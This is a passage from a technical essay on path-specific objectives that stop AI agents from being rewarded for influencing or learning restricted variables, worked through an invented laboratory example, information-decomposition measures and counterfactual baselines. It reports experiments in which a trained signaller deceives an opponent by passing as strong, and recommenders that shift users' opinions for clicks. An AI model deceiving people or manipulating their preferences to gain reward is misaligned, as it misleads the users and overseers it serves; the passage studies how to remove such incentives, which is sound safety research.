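This is the utility the agent would get by taking action a if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under ā. In the earlier recommender example, clicks were 2 + D + 3O, and showing political posts raised both D and the opinion O from 0 to 1. If opinion is delicate and apolitical posts are the default, political posts score 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 clicks instead of the 6 they would attract. They still score higher than apolitical posts, which get 2, but the objective no longer counts the three clicks that came from changing the user's opinion.

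The proof has two parts. First, G′ omits every arrow into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state, at the current step and all later ones. No directed path runs from the current action to any later delicate variable, so by Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 18 the reduced diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on those variables. Second, Pearl's construction specifies the values to use along the cut arrows. The action can no longer reach Z, so each delicate variable takes its value under ā, and every function that has a delicate variable as an input uses that value. All other inputs follow from a as usual.

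The incentive result applies to the reduced diagram, but the agent acts in the original world, where its actions still affect Z. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained on the path-specific objective behaves optimally for the modified model. Its incentives are therefore the ones shown by G′, though it may still change Z as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, write the method as a three-step algorithm: reduce the graph, fill in the other agents' policies and the "natural" distributions of variables that have lost inputs, then train the agent in the resulting model. They tested it on two small games. In the first, a signaller who is strong with probability 0.9 defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an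 attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Without the restriction, it always defends, so a weak signaller passes for a strong one. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's decision to the opponent's, only the reward for suiting its type remained, and the signaller learned to retreat when weak.

The objective worked less well in the second game, where the signaller could earn utility only by influencing another player's bet, honestly or deceptively. Cutting the arrow between them removed both the deception and the honest communication, so every policy was equally good and the agent learned nothing. A path-specific objective can guide the agent only if it leaves some permitted route to reward. Shielding, a rival method that checks each policy for deception before the agent may adopt it, found the best honest policy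 in both games.

### A procedure for information gain

No published work appears to apply path-specific objectives to information gain, so the construction below combines published parts. It takes the rule for cut arrows from Pearl and the objective from Farquhar and colleagues, and adds a reward that depends on beliefs.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) describes an existing framework for such rewards. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief b about it. A ρ-POMDP adds a reward ρ(b) that depends on this belief. In the simplest class of problems in the paper, tests change the agent's belief without changing the hidden state, as TEST and PROBE do in the laboratory. The reward for each test is the information gain about the whole hidden state. In the laboratory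 this would include the donor, so we count only the gain about the permitted variable.

Designers can then score a candidate action in six steps.

1. List the restricted belief nodes. Include any memory, file or data record from which the agent could recover the same information.
2. Cut every arrow into those nodes that carries an effect of the agent's action, whether directly or through something else the action changes.
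3. Choose a default action ā, and a future policy π for any decisions that come later.
4. Draw a set of random inputs, simulate the default action and record the restricted beliefs it leads to.
5. Simulate the candidate action with the same random inputs. Wherever a function takes a restricted belief as an input, supply the recorded belief instead.
6. Subtract the final entropy of the belief about the permitted variables from their initial entropy, and average the result over many draws.

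For the laboratory, the score of an action a is

G(a) = E[1 − H(K_S(a, K_F,ā))]

Here K_F,ā is the belief about F after the default action, and K_S(a, K_F,ā) is the belief about S that follows from action a and this substituted belief. The 1 is the initial entropy of S.

The simulation must set values for S and F, which the agent does not know. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in partially observable problems, the agent may be unable to compute its own path-specific objective because part of the state is hidden from it, but its designers can compute the objective if they know that part. The designers of a simulated laboratory know it because they draw the facts themselves, but in a real laboratory they would have to estimate what the agent would have believed under the default.

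### The laboratory example under the new objective

K_F is the only restricted belief node in the laboratory, and the only arrow to cut is the one from A to K_F. The default action is WAIT, which collects no data, so the recorded belief about the donor is 1/2 in every draw. The example has one decision, so it needs no future policy yet.

To score PROBE, we redo the inference about S with the substituted belief in place of the agent's real knowledge of F. A reading of 0 means that S equals F, so without a direct measurement of S, Bayes' rule gives

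K_S = (0.5 × K_F) / (0.5 × K_F + 0.5 × (1 − K_F)) = K_F

If the assay reads 1, the same calculation gives K_S = 1 − K_F. With K_F at 1/2, K_S stays at 1/2 after either reading. Its entropy is then 1 bit, so PROBE scores 1 − 1 = 0 in every draw.

TEST leaves the agent's belief about F at 1/2, so the substitution doesn't change TEST's score of 0.278 bits. WAIT still scores 0.

| Action | Real information gain about S (bits) | Path-specific score (bits) |
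|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0 | 0 |
| TEST | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| PROBE | 1 | 0 |

The agent now chooses TEST. It gives up 0.722 bits of permitted knowledge, which is the advantage PROBE gained from reading the donor's identity.

The instrumental control incentive on K_F is also gone. In the modified model, K_F has its WAIT value whatever the agent does, so no action can change it. This also holds at nonzero assay error rates. Leaving F out of the reward worked only when the assay was too unreliable to make PROBE worthwhile, but the new objective gives PROBE a score of 0 even with a perfect assay.

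The score must come from the simulated belief about S, not the agent's actual belief. An agent that chooses PROBE becomes certain of S after the assay. If designers rewarded the reduction in its actual uncertainty, the agent would receive the full bit and would again be rewarded for learning through the restricted path.

However, a score of 0 does not penalise PROBE. If the laboratory had no TEST action, WAIT and PROBE would tie, and an agent that broke ties at random would read the donor's identity half the time. Sahbane and colleagues' signaller faced a similar tie in the second game, where every policy became equally good. A small penalty for collecting data would break the tie between WAIT and PROBE. Cooper and Velasquez subtract such a penalty from the value of each test. With a penalty of 0.05 bits each, TEST would score 0.228 and PROBE would score −0.05, which is worse than doing nothing.

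### Decisions that come later

Most exploring agents act many times, so the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. A default for the current step alone does not determine how the restricted beliefs would develop. A comment on Armstrong's note points out that computing the probabilities of the channel B requires a policy for the rest of the game.

Farquhar and colleagues handle this by imputing to the later steps the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow. Once a decision has a policy, it behaves like any other variable in the model, as Carey and colleagues had already set out. That leaves one free decision, so the single-decision definitions apply. But the imputed policy may take restricted beliefs as inputs, and these need replacing too.

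A two-step variant of the laboratory example, also invented, shows why. Instead of the fixed assay, the agent has two reagents to choose from. Reagent 0 reads S perfectly in samples from donor 0 and gives no result in samples from donor 1. Reagent 1 works the other way round. The agent first picks WAIT, TEST or PROBE and then uses one reagent. The imputed policy is to use the reagent that works for whichever donor seems more likely, or reagent 0 if both seem equally likely.

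After WAIT, the agent uses reagent 0, which works half the time, so it gains 0.5 bits on average. TEST adds 0.278 bits in the half of cases where the reagent fails, which raises the average to 0.639 bits. After PROBE, the agent always picks the right reagent and gains the full bit.

If the designers substitute the WAIT belief only when they compute K_S, PROBE's score doesn't change. A reagent that gives a result reveals S outright, so the final inference doesn't depend on K_F. Knowledge of the donor has already affected the score by guiding the choice of reagent. If that choice is also based on the substituted belief, the simulated agent faces even odds, uses reagent 0 and gets a result half the time.

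| First action | Real gain (bits) | Score if only the final inference uses the substituted belief | Score if the choice of reagent uses it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TEST | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| PROBE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent still chooses PROBE under the incomplete substitution, because a path runs from its first action through K_F and the choice of reagent to the assay result. It chooses TEST under the complete substitution. Proposition 1 requires the complete substitution, in which default values replace the delicate variables in every function, including those for later actions, so changing only the reward calculation implements a different objective.

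The objective removes the reward for acquiring restricted knowledge, but the agent can still use restricted knowledge it already has. The substitution applies only to the simulated future, so the objective for the second decision leaves beliefs from earlier steps as they are. If somebody has told the agent which donor the sample came from, it can use the matching reagent and earn the full bit at that step.

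It is therefore important to keep the two scores separate. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If designers added the bit gained at the second step to the first action's score, PROBE would again become the best first action. The first action's score must include only those later gains that the agent would make in the simulation with the substituted belief.

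Over several steps, an action can also affect a restricted belief indirectly, through other variables. The same problem arises in statistics when patients receive repeated treatments. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) considers two treatments and two intermediate variables, M and L, each measured after each treatment. The functions for M use the reference treatments in place of the actual ones, but the second measurement of M also depends on the first measurement of L, which responds to the actual first treatment. That treatment therefore still influences M. This design suits a researcher who wants to count the indirect effect, but it would still let actions influence a restricted belief through other variables. This is why Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state as well as those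 from the actions.

Another difficulty arises if the agent can change how it will make decisions later. The discussion under Armstrong's note describes an agent that updates its probabilities for the channel as evidence comes in, but treats the channel at each step as independent of its current action. Early on, this agent might prefer to turn itself into one that keeps its current probabilities permanently. Imputing a future policy determines how the designers score the current action, but it does not guarantee that the agent will want its later self to keep using the same objective.

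## Why information cannot always be divided between paths

Amounts of information flowing along different paths don't simply add up, so the path-specific score can't be described as the agent's information gain minus the information that flowed through the restricted variable. Ay and Polani (2006) explain why in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. Hydrologists can trace a river with dye because flows of matter add together. If information behaved the same way, designers could measure the amount on each path and reward only what came through the permitted ones. In the laboratory example, however, the amounts on the separate paths can add up to less or more than the total.

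### A bit that belongs to neither variable

The assay result Y gives 1 bit about the pair S and F, since it shows whether they match, but it gives 0 bits about either one alone.

The chain rule splits the gain about the pair into two steps, and we can take the steps in either order:

I(S, F; Y) = I(F; Y) + I(S; Y | F) = 0 + 1

I(S, F; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(F; Y | S) = 0 + 1

If we first subtract what the assay reveals about either F or S, the whole bit is left for the other. Both calculations are correct, so designers who wanted to deduct "the restricted part" could justify deducting nothing or everything.

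The reward for PROBE has the same problem. The agent reads F, which gives it 0 bits about S, and then sees the assay result, which gives it the full bit. If it read F after the assay, the assay would give 0 bits and F would give 1. A rule that credits each observation with the gain when it arrives would therefore deduct nothing for reading the donor's identity, because in the laboratory the agent reads it first.

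Joseph and colleagues use a rule of this kind, which subtracts what earlier steps already account for, so an earlier step can lower a later reward but never raise it. This suits a reward for learning how the whole environment works. If observations are independent of each other once the target is known, an earlier one cannot make a later one more informative about that target. A reward for S alone does not meet this condition, because once S is known, the reading of F determines the assay result. Having that reading raises the information the assay gives about S from 0 bits to 1.

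James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, found the same ambiguity in transfer entropy, a popular measure of how much one time series helps predict the next value of another, given the other's past. In their example, each new value of Y is the XOR of the previous values of X and Y, and X is a series of fair coin tosses. Transfer entropy conditions on Y's past and attributes 1 bit per step to X. Conditioning on X's past instead attributes the same bit to Y's past. They conclude that the bit comes from both series together. They argue that the mistake is to treat conditioning as subtraction. I(S; Y | F) is the information that S and Y share given F, which can be more than they share without it.

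Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a framework that gives such shared bits a category of their own. Partial information decomposition splits what two observations, O₁ and O₂, reveal about S into four parts: redundant information R, which either observation provides; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information C, which they provide only in combination. The parts satisfy

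I(S; O₁) = R + U₁

I(S; O₂) = R + U₂

I(S; O₁, O₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + C

Therefore I(S; O₂ | O₁) = U₂ + C, so conditioning on O₁ removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. For PROBE, let O₁ be the reading of F and O₂ the assay result. Neither alone reveals anything about S, so if no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the full bit is synergy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses the same elimination argument and calls XOR the canonical example. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) proves that when an intervention makes two causes independent, redundancy is zero and synergy equals the joint information minus the two single terms. With S and F as the causes of the assay result, the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

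Designers who classify the bit as synergy still have to decide whether to reward it. PROBE keeps its full reward if they count synergy as permitted and loses all of it if they count synergy as restricted.

In larger systems, researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the parts. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decomposition can always have parts that are never negative, obey a chain rule for the target, and stay the same when the values are relabelled. Ordinary mutual information has all three properties. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) discusses a case with exactly the laboratory's structure, in which the variables are two fair bits and their XOR, and the target is all three together. The total is 2 bits, but several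 widely accepted assumptions lead to three parts of 1 bit each. Each variable can be read directly or worked out from the other two, and the decomposition counts this overlap three times. The paper also constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals, so no general formula can recover the total from the parts. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) applies similar algebra to the effects of interventions and acknowledges similar limitations.

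### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Suppose the laboratory agent has a fourth action, BOTH, which runs TEST and PROBE together. It learns S with certainty and gains 1 bit.

We find the part of the information that avoids K_F by keeping the direct measurement and setting K_F to its WAIT value of 1/2, which leaves 0.278 bits. We find the part that goes through K_F alone by blanking out the measurement and keeping the agent's knowledge of the donor, which leaves 1 bit. The parts add up to 1.278 bits, although the agent had only 1 bit to learn.

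The excess is redundancy. Let O₁ now be the direct measurement, and let O₂ be the reading of F together with the assay result. The equations become R + U₁ = 0.278, R + U₂ = 1 and R + U₁ + U₂ + C = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives U₁ + C = 0, so both are zero if no part is negative. The redundancy is then 0.278 bits, and the route through the donor provides 0.722 bits that the measurement does not.

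The amount to deduct for F again depends on the order in which we count the routes. We deduct 1 bit if we count F's route first, but 0.722 bits if we count it after the direct measurement. The direct measurement provides 0.278 bits on its own and adds nothing once we have counted F's route.

Interaction information, an older measure, combines synergy and redundancy in one number. It is the information that one observation gives about S when we know the other observation, minus the information it gives when we don't. This is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for PROBE and 0 − 0.278 = −0.278 bits for BOTH. A system with equal amounts of synergy and redundancy would score zero, the same as a system whose observations did not interact. Williams and Beer attribute the measure's puzzling negative values to this mixing of synergy and redundancy.

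### Three measures of information along a causal link

Several researchers have tried to measure information along causal links by using interventions instead of correlations alone. Ay and Polani define the information flow from F to Y as

I(F → Y) = Σ p(f) Σ p(y | do(f)) log₂ [p(y | do(f)) / Σ p(f′) p(y | do(f′))]

where the sums run over f, y and f′ respectively. This is mutual information recalculated as if somebody set F by hand, so a common cause of F and Y cannot create a flow between them. In a second version, the experimenter also imposes values on other variables.

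In the laboratory, setting F by hand leaves the assay result at even odds, so the flow from F to Y is 0 bits. If we also set S, the result depends entirely on F and the flow is 1 bit. Ay and Polani give a similar example in which two nodes copy one random bit and a third node takes the XOR of the copies. The output is always 0, but once an experimenter sets one copy, 1 bit flows from the source to the output. Setting a node can also block a flow, for example when it is the only node between two others. Ay and Polani connect these increases and decreases to synergy, which can be positive or negative. James and colleagues conjecture that this measure also fails to separate joint influence from influence between pairs.

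Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) object to both versions in *Quantifying causal influences*. When S is not imposed, the flow is zero even though the assay needs F. When other causes are imposed, the result can depend on which cause produced which, even if the joint distribution stays the same.

Their alternative is to cut an arrow, replace the input it carried with an independent random draw from the source's distribution, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original joint distribution to the new one. For a vaccine, this means comparing letting patients choose whether to take it with giving out the same number of doses at random.

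Cutting the arrow from F to Y makes the assay result independent of the real donor. Four combinations of S, F and Y each have probability 1/4 before the cut, and all eight each have probability 1/8 after it. The strength of the arrow is therefore log₂[(1/4)/(1/8)] = 1 bit. The arrow from S to Y also has a strength of 1 bit, and the combined strength of the two arrows is still 1 bit.

The opposite happens with redundant arrows. Janzing and colleagues describe an encoder that sends several copies of one bit to a decoder, which takes a majority vote. With three copies, cutting any single arrow into the decoder changes nothing, so each arrow has a strength of zero, but all three together have a strength of 1 bit. The strength of an arrow measures the effect of cutting it. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that arrow strength doesn't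 work for attributing contributions to causes, which it was not designed to do.

Both measures average over all values of a cause, but a designer usually wants to score one action. Schamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective*, illustrate the difference with a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending a great deal, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero. Schamberg and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a single value of a cause as the divergence between the outcome's distribution under that value and its distribution when the cause varies naturally. In the laboratory example, setting F to 1 has an effect of 0 bits on the assay result, or 1 bit if we know S.

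Their indirect effect comes closest to what designers would want to deduct. For PROBE, it compares the distribution of the final belief K_S with the distribution that would result if K_F varied as it naturally does. Suppose the agent normally chooses PROBE with probability p and otherwise waits. Under PROBE, K_S is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the comparison distribution, each of those values has probability p/2, and K_S is 1/2 with probability 1 − p. The indirect effect is therefore log₂(1/p).

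| Measure | What it quantifies in the laboratory | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ay and Polani | Flow from F to Y | 0 |
| Ay and Polani | Flow from F to Y with S imposed | 1 |
| Janzing and colleagues | Strength of the arrow from F to Y | 1 |
| Schamberg and colleagues | Effect of one value of F on Y | 0 |
| Schamberg and colleagues | The same effect, given S | 1 |
| Schamberg and colleagues | Indirect effect of PROBE on K_S through K_F | log₂(1/p) |

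The last figure is 1 bit for an agent that probes half the time and 3.32 bits for one that probes a tenth of the time. The second value is more than three times the total uncertainty about S, and the figure grows without limit as probing becomes rarer. Designers could not sensibly subtract this measure from an information gain, because it reflects how unusual the resulting belief is rather than how much the agent learned.

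Schamberg and colleagues also point out that direct and indirect effects can add up to more than the total. A birth control pill might raise the risk of blood clots directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the total would be zero, but the direct and indirect effects would each still be positive because a divergence cannot be negative.

### Recomputing the gain instead of dividing it

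The path-specific objective calculates a single information gain with K_F at its default value, so there is no need to divide the information between variables. Under this objective, PROBE scores 0 and BOTH scores 0.278 bits.

The calculation still reflects a choice about overlapping information. The objective gives no reward for PROBE's bit, which is synergy between the donor's identity and the assay result. It fully rewards the 0.278 bits that BOTH could learn by either route, which are redundancy. Designers who reject this treatment would need a different objective. BOTH also ties with TEST, so the agent again needs the small penalty per test that separated WAIT from PROBE to give it a reason to leave the donor alone.

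The value that replaces K_F also matters. Suppose designers replaced it with a random draw, as Janzing and colleagues do when they cut a wire. Under PROBE, K_F is always 0 or 1, so the draw would be a confident belief about the donor that was wrong half the time. Combined with the assay result, it would produce an equally confident belief about S, with zero entropy. The reward of 1 − H(K_S) would then be a full bit, even though the belief was effectively a guess. The default belief of 1/2 avoids this because it represents ignorance about the donor.

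### Splitting a joint belief into nodes

The objective requires a state that is already divided into delicate and robust parts. In a content-recommendation experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, this division is easy because the simulation represents users' preferences and loyalty as separate quantities. Beliefs are harder to divide. A joint belief about two bits, S and F, assigns probabilities to four combinations. These probabilities add up to 1, so the belief has three free numbers. Two of them are given by the separate beliefs about S and F. The third describes how S and F are related, so it belongs to neither belief alone.

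The original laboratory example avoids the problem because K_F is the agent's belief before the assay, when it still treats S and F as independent. An agent that continues to act after the assay no longer treats them as independent. Suppose it runs TEST, the measurement reads 1 and the assay reads 0. The assay result means that S and F match, so the agent assigns probability 0.8 to both being 1 and 0.2 to both being 0. The probability it assigns to F = 1 has risen to 0.8, whereas after WAIT and the same assay result it would be 1/2.

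Designers can't reset only this belief to 1/2. If the agent still knows that the facts match, even odds on F imply even odds on S, so the agent loses what it learned from the permitted measurement.

One alternative is to keep the agent's separate belief about S, replace its belief about F with 1/2, and multiply the two. Another is to replay the evidence from the agent's original beliefs, leaving out the restricted part, which here is PROBE's reading. After TEST there is no PROBE reading to leave out, so replaying the evidence gives the beliefs the agent already has.

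| S, F | Actual belief after TEST | Separate beliefs multiplied | Evidence replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Multiplying resets F and preserves the 0.8 for S, but it erases the fact that S and F match. That fact may be useful later. If the laboratory published the donor's identity regardless of what the agent did, an agent that remembered the match would know S for certain, but an agent with the multiplied beliefs would stay at 0.8.

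The more serious fault appears after PROBE. By then the agent has used the donor's identity to work out S, so its separate belief about S is certain. Multiplying resets the belief about F but keeps that certainty, so PROBE again gets the full bit. Replaying the evidence without the reading of F correctly gives PROBE a score of 0, because the assay then shows only whether the two facts match and the odds on S stay even.

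Replaying does not return the belief about F to 1/2 after TEST, because the agent inferred the donor's likely identity from permitted evidence. To undo that inference, designers would have to discard either the measurement, losing 0.278 bits of information about S, or the assay result, losing the knowledge that the facts match. The assay result is a single bit about both facts, so they cannot keep only part of it. Replaying also requires a record of every observation, labelled by source, which a neural network that folds each observation into its memory may not keep.

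Replaying is the safer rule for scoring actions because multiplying restores the reward for PROBE. It also makes PROBE's reading, a particular source of evidence, the restricted node. The agent's belief about the donor can still change whenever permitted evidence bears on it.

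## Choosing and estimating the counterfactual baseline

WAIT is a convenient default in the laboratory because it always leaves the belief about the donor at 1/2. An agent that works for months on samples that other people also handle and label has no such simple default. Its designers have to decide what it would have done by default, then estimate what it would have believed as a result.

### What a baseline needs

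A baseline has three parts: a default action for the current step, a policy for later steps, and a method of estimating the restricted beliefs that would follow. Farquhar and colleagues require that the estimate not depend on anything the current action affects, because that would create a path from the action to the restricted belief and restore the incentive. They also require that it not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the standard proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

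Designers can break the first condition by accident. Suppose they estimate the default belief by counting how often the laboratory's logs show that the agent knew the donor. Every PROBE then raises the estimate, which raises the credit the agent receives for donor knowledge on later samples. Farquhar and colleagues find a similar problem in an earlier method, which moves recommender systems to a different simulated environment at every step. The systems return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive to change users' preferences but does not remove it.

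### Three ways to estimate the default belief

Farquhar and colleagues propose three schemes, which carry over to beliefs as follows.

| Scheme | What the designers supply | Applied to the belief about the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A default policy they trust, and a simulator | Simulate the default policy and record K_F at each step |
| State baseline | A rule for how the restricted state develops | Assume, say, a 1% chance per day that a label reveals the donor |
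| Fixed state | One recorded value | Keep K_F at 1/2 throughout |

The policy baseline is the most principled of the three, but it requires a simulator good enough to predict what would have happened. The other two are approximations. A state baseline is suitable when designers know how the restricted state usually develops, and a fixed state is suitable when the restricted state changes little. In the original laboratory, with WAIT as the default, all three baselines give 1/2.

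A state baseline for a rational agent's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction. If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to F = 1 today, the probabilities it might assign tomorrow must average 1/2, because an agent that expected to become more confident that F = 1 should already be more confident. The baseline can therefore let K_F spread out towards 0 and 1, as long as its expected value stays the same. Baselines for tastes don't have this constraint. In Farquhar and colleagues' content-recommendation simulation, the state baseline assumes that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

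In the simulation, all three schemes reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline, which recommended topics at random, did slightly better. None added more than 15% to the training time. The choice of scheme matters more when the default policy itself collects restricted knowledge.

### A default that already probes

Suppose the designers use an existing laboratory procedure as their default, and this procedure looks up the donor for half of all samples. In half of the draws, the recorded belief about F is certain and correct, so the assay reveals S whatever the agent does, and every action scores 1 bit. In the other half, the recorded belief is 1/2, and the scores are the same as before. TEST therefore averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.278 = 0.639 bits.

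| How often the default probes | WAIT | PROBE | TEST | TEST's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.639 | 0.139 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

PROBE never scores more than WAIT, so the agent still gains nothing by reading the donor's identity. But the objective now credits a waiting agent with half a bit that it hasn't learned, which halves the advantage of the permitted action, measuring S directly. If each test carries the penalty of 0.05 bits used earlier, TEST stops being worthwhile once the default probes more than 82% of samples.

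The recorded belief also has to come from the same draw as the facts. Otherwise the objective would sometimes reward confidence in the wrong donor, the same fault that ruled out replacing K_F with a random draw.

Doing nothing is not always a suitable default either. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the agent's effects with those of inaction, and points out that the agent then receives no penalty for harm that inaction would also have caused. For a car already on the road, a better default might be to keep following the road, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also warns that inaction is not always safe. If the laboratory's software displayed the donor's record unless somebody closed it, a WAIT default would put the agent in the bottom row of the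 table.

The default can also be the agent's own current policy, with its behaviour sampled separately. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the decoupled approval method this way. A laboratory agent that probed half the time would start in the middle row, and TEST's advantage would grow as the agent gave up probing. But the baseline would then change throughout training, which breaks the second condition.

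### Why experiments cannot always reveal the score

To score TEST, designers must combine the belief about S that follows from TEST with the belief about F that would have followed from the default, but no sample undergoes both actions. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers: what an observer sees, what happens when somebody acts, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. Designers can answer second-layer questions by experiment, but a path-specific score belongs to the third layer.

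Experiments can identify some path-specific effects but not others. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through painkillers. Experiments can therefore identify the effect AZT would have on survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT. They can't identify the corresponding effect for antibiotics. Because pneumonia also affects survival directly, that calculation needs each patient's pneumonia both with and without AZT.

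Pneumonia is a recanting witness here. The name compares it to a witness in court who changes their story. A variable W is a recanting witness for the effect of an action X on an outcome Y if

- a counted path runs from X to W;
- a counted path runs from W to Y;
- an excluded path also runs from W to Y.

If the graph contains such a variable, experiments cannot identify the effect in general. If it contains none, they can, provided that each random input in the model feeds only one variable. (Farquhar and colleagues' restatement of this criterion has a stray "no" that reverses it.)

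The proof constructs two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but different values for the effect. Let X be 0 or 1, and let W depend on X and on a random input with three equally likely values.

| Random input | First model: W if X = 0 / if X = 1 | Second model: W if X = 0 / if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In both models, W equals 1 with probability 2/3 when X = 0 and probability 1/3 when X = 1. Each experimental trial lets us observe W for only one value of X, so we can't tell from experiments which values of W belong in the same row.

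Now let V copy W, and let Y be 1 if W, V or a fair coin flip is 1. Suppose we count the effect through V but not the effect along the direct arrow from W to Y. To find the effect of X = 1 relative to X = 0, we give V the value W would have under X = 1, and give Y's direct input the value W would have under X = 0. In the first model, one of these values is always 1, so Y is always 1. In the second, both are 0 in a third of cases, and Y then equals the coin flip, so the probability that Y = 1 is 5/6.

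A single recanting witness can make several path-specific effects unidentifiable. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment that reaches an outcome by four routes. Switching the routes off one at a time gives five average outcomes. Four are identifiable from data, but the fifth requires a witness to take two values at once. Two of the four path-specific effects depend on that fifth average, so neither is identifiable without stronger assumptions.

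### TEST's reading as a recanting witness

In the original laboratory diagram, K_F is the agent's belief before the assay, so TEST's reading M does not affect it. The only cut arrow runs from the action to K_F. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) expresses this restriction as a rule that each arrow leaving the treatment can carry only one treatment value.

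If the agent later studies more samples from the same donor, K_F must also cover its belief after the assay. TEST's reading and the assay result together inform the agent about both S and F, so arrows run from M to K_S and K_F. Only one of the two resulting paths from M to the reward counts, which makes M a recanting witness. The inference about S must use M as TEST produced it, and the inference about F must use M as the default would have produced it on the same sample.

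The witness M causes no trouble when WAIT is the default. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, show that a witness is not an obstacle if its values under the two actions are statistically independent, or if one is a function of the other. M is always blank under WAIT, and a constant is independent of everything, so designers can learn all they need about M by running TEST on some samples and WAIT on others.

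The difficulty returns when the default collects its own data. Suppose the default is to measure S with a cheaper instrument that is also wrong 20% of the time, and each sample can be measured only once. Experiments can establish both error rates, but the share of samples that both instruments would misread could be anything from 0 to 20%, and no experiment can narrow that range. The share makes no difference if the score adds the gain about this sample to a later gain about another, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. It matters when one inference uses both readings, for example if the belief about the donor guides the choice of a second test on the same sample.

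A WAIT default also protects only the current step, because the policy for later steps may take measurements, and what it measures may depend on the earlier action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify their path-specific effects over more than one time step, because the robust state after the first action affects both the reward and the later delicate state.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the criterion to repeated treatments and hidden causes. The witness can then be a group of variables, which the paper calls a recanting district. The laboratory has one if the experimenters cannot see S and F. S is then a hidden common cause of M and the assay result, and F is a hidden common cause of the assay result and any belief K_F formed by PROBE. M, the assay result and K_F therefore belong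 to one group, in which M responds to the actual action and K_F responds to the default. A default that reveals nothing about F again removes the problem, because K_F stays at 1/2 before the assay.

### Cross-world assumptions

Even without a recanting witness, experiments determine the score only under an assumption they cannot test. Robins and Richardson use the example of a trial in which smokers either stop or continue, with blood pressure measured after one month and heart attacks counted after three months. Researchers want to know how many heart attacks there would be if people smoked but had the blood pressure of non-smokers.

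The standard formula takes the heart-attack rate among smokers at each blood-pressure level and weights it by how common that level is among non-smokers. It is correct if each person's blood pressure without smoking is independent of whether they would have a heart attack while smoking at a given blood pressure. This is a cross-world assumption because it relates a person's heart-attack outcome if they smoke to the same person's blood pressure if they don't.

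Cross-world independence holds automatically in structural causal models whose random inputs are all independent. Robins and Richardson compare these with weaker causal models that make the same predictions about ordinary experiments without that assumption. They construct a case in which every experimental prediction is right but the calculated direct effect is wrong. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the “cross-world” independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, add that background knowledge rarely justifies the assumption either.

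Designers who prefer to avoid cross-world assumptions can calculate bounds. In Avin and colleagues' example, experiments alone show that the probability of Y = 1 lies between 5/6 and 1, and one of the two models gives 5/6 while the other gives 1. Robins and Richardson derive bounds for the smoking case and find that they can be quite informative. Bounds are often enough for choosing an action, because an agent only needs to rank its options. If the lowest possible score for TEST is above the highest possible score for WAIT, the agent can choose TEST without knowing either score exactly.

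Stronger assumptions can give an exact answer despite a witness. Avin and colleagues give linear models as an example. Robins and Richardson show that, for a continuous witness, it is enough to assume that the treatment never changes how people rank on it. They advise against adopting such assumptions merely to get an answer, since different assumptions lead to different formulas and we cannot tell from the data which is right.

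### Simulating, splitting or staging the default

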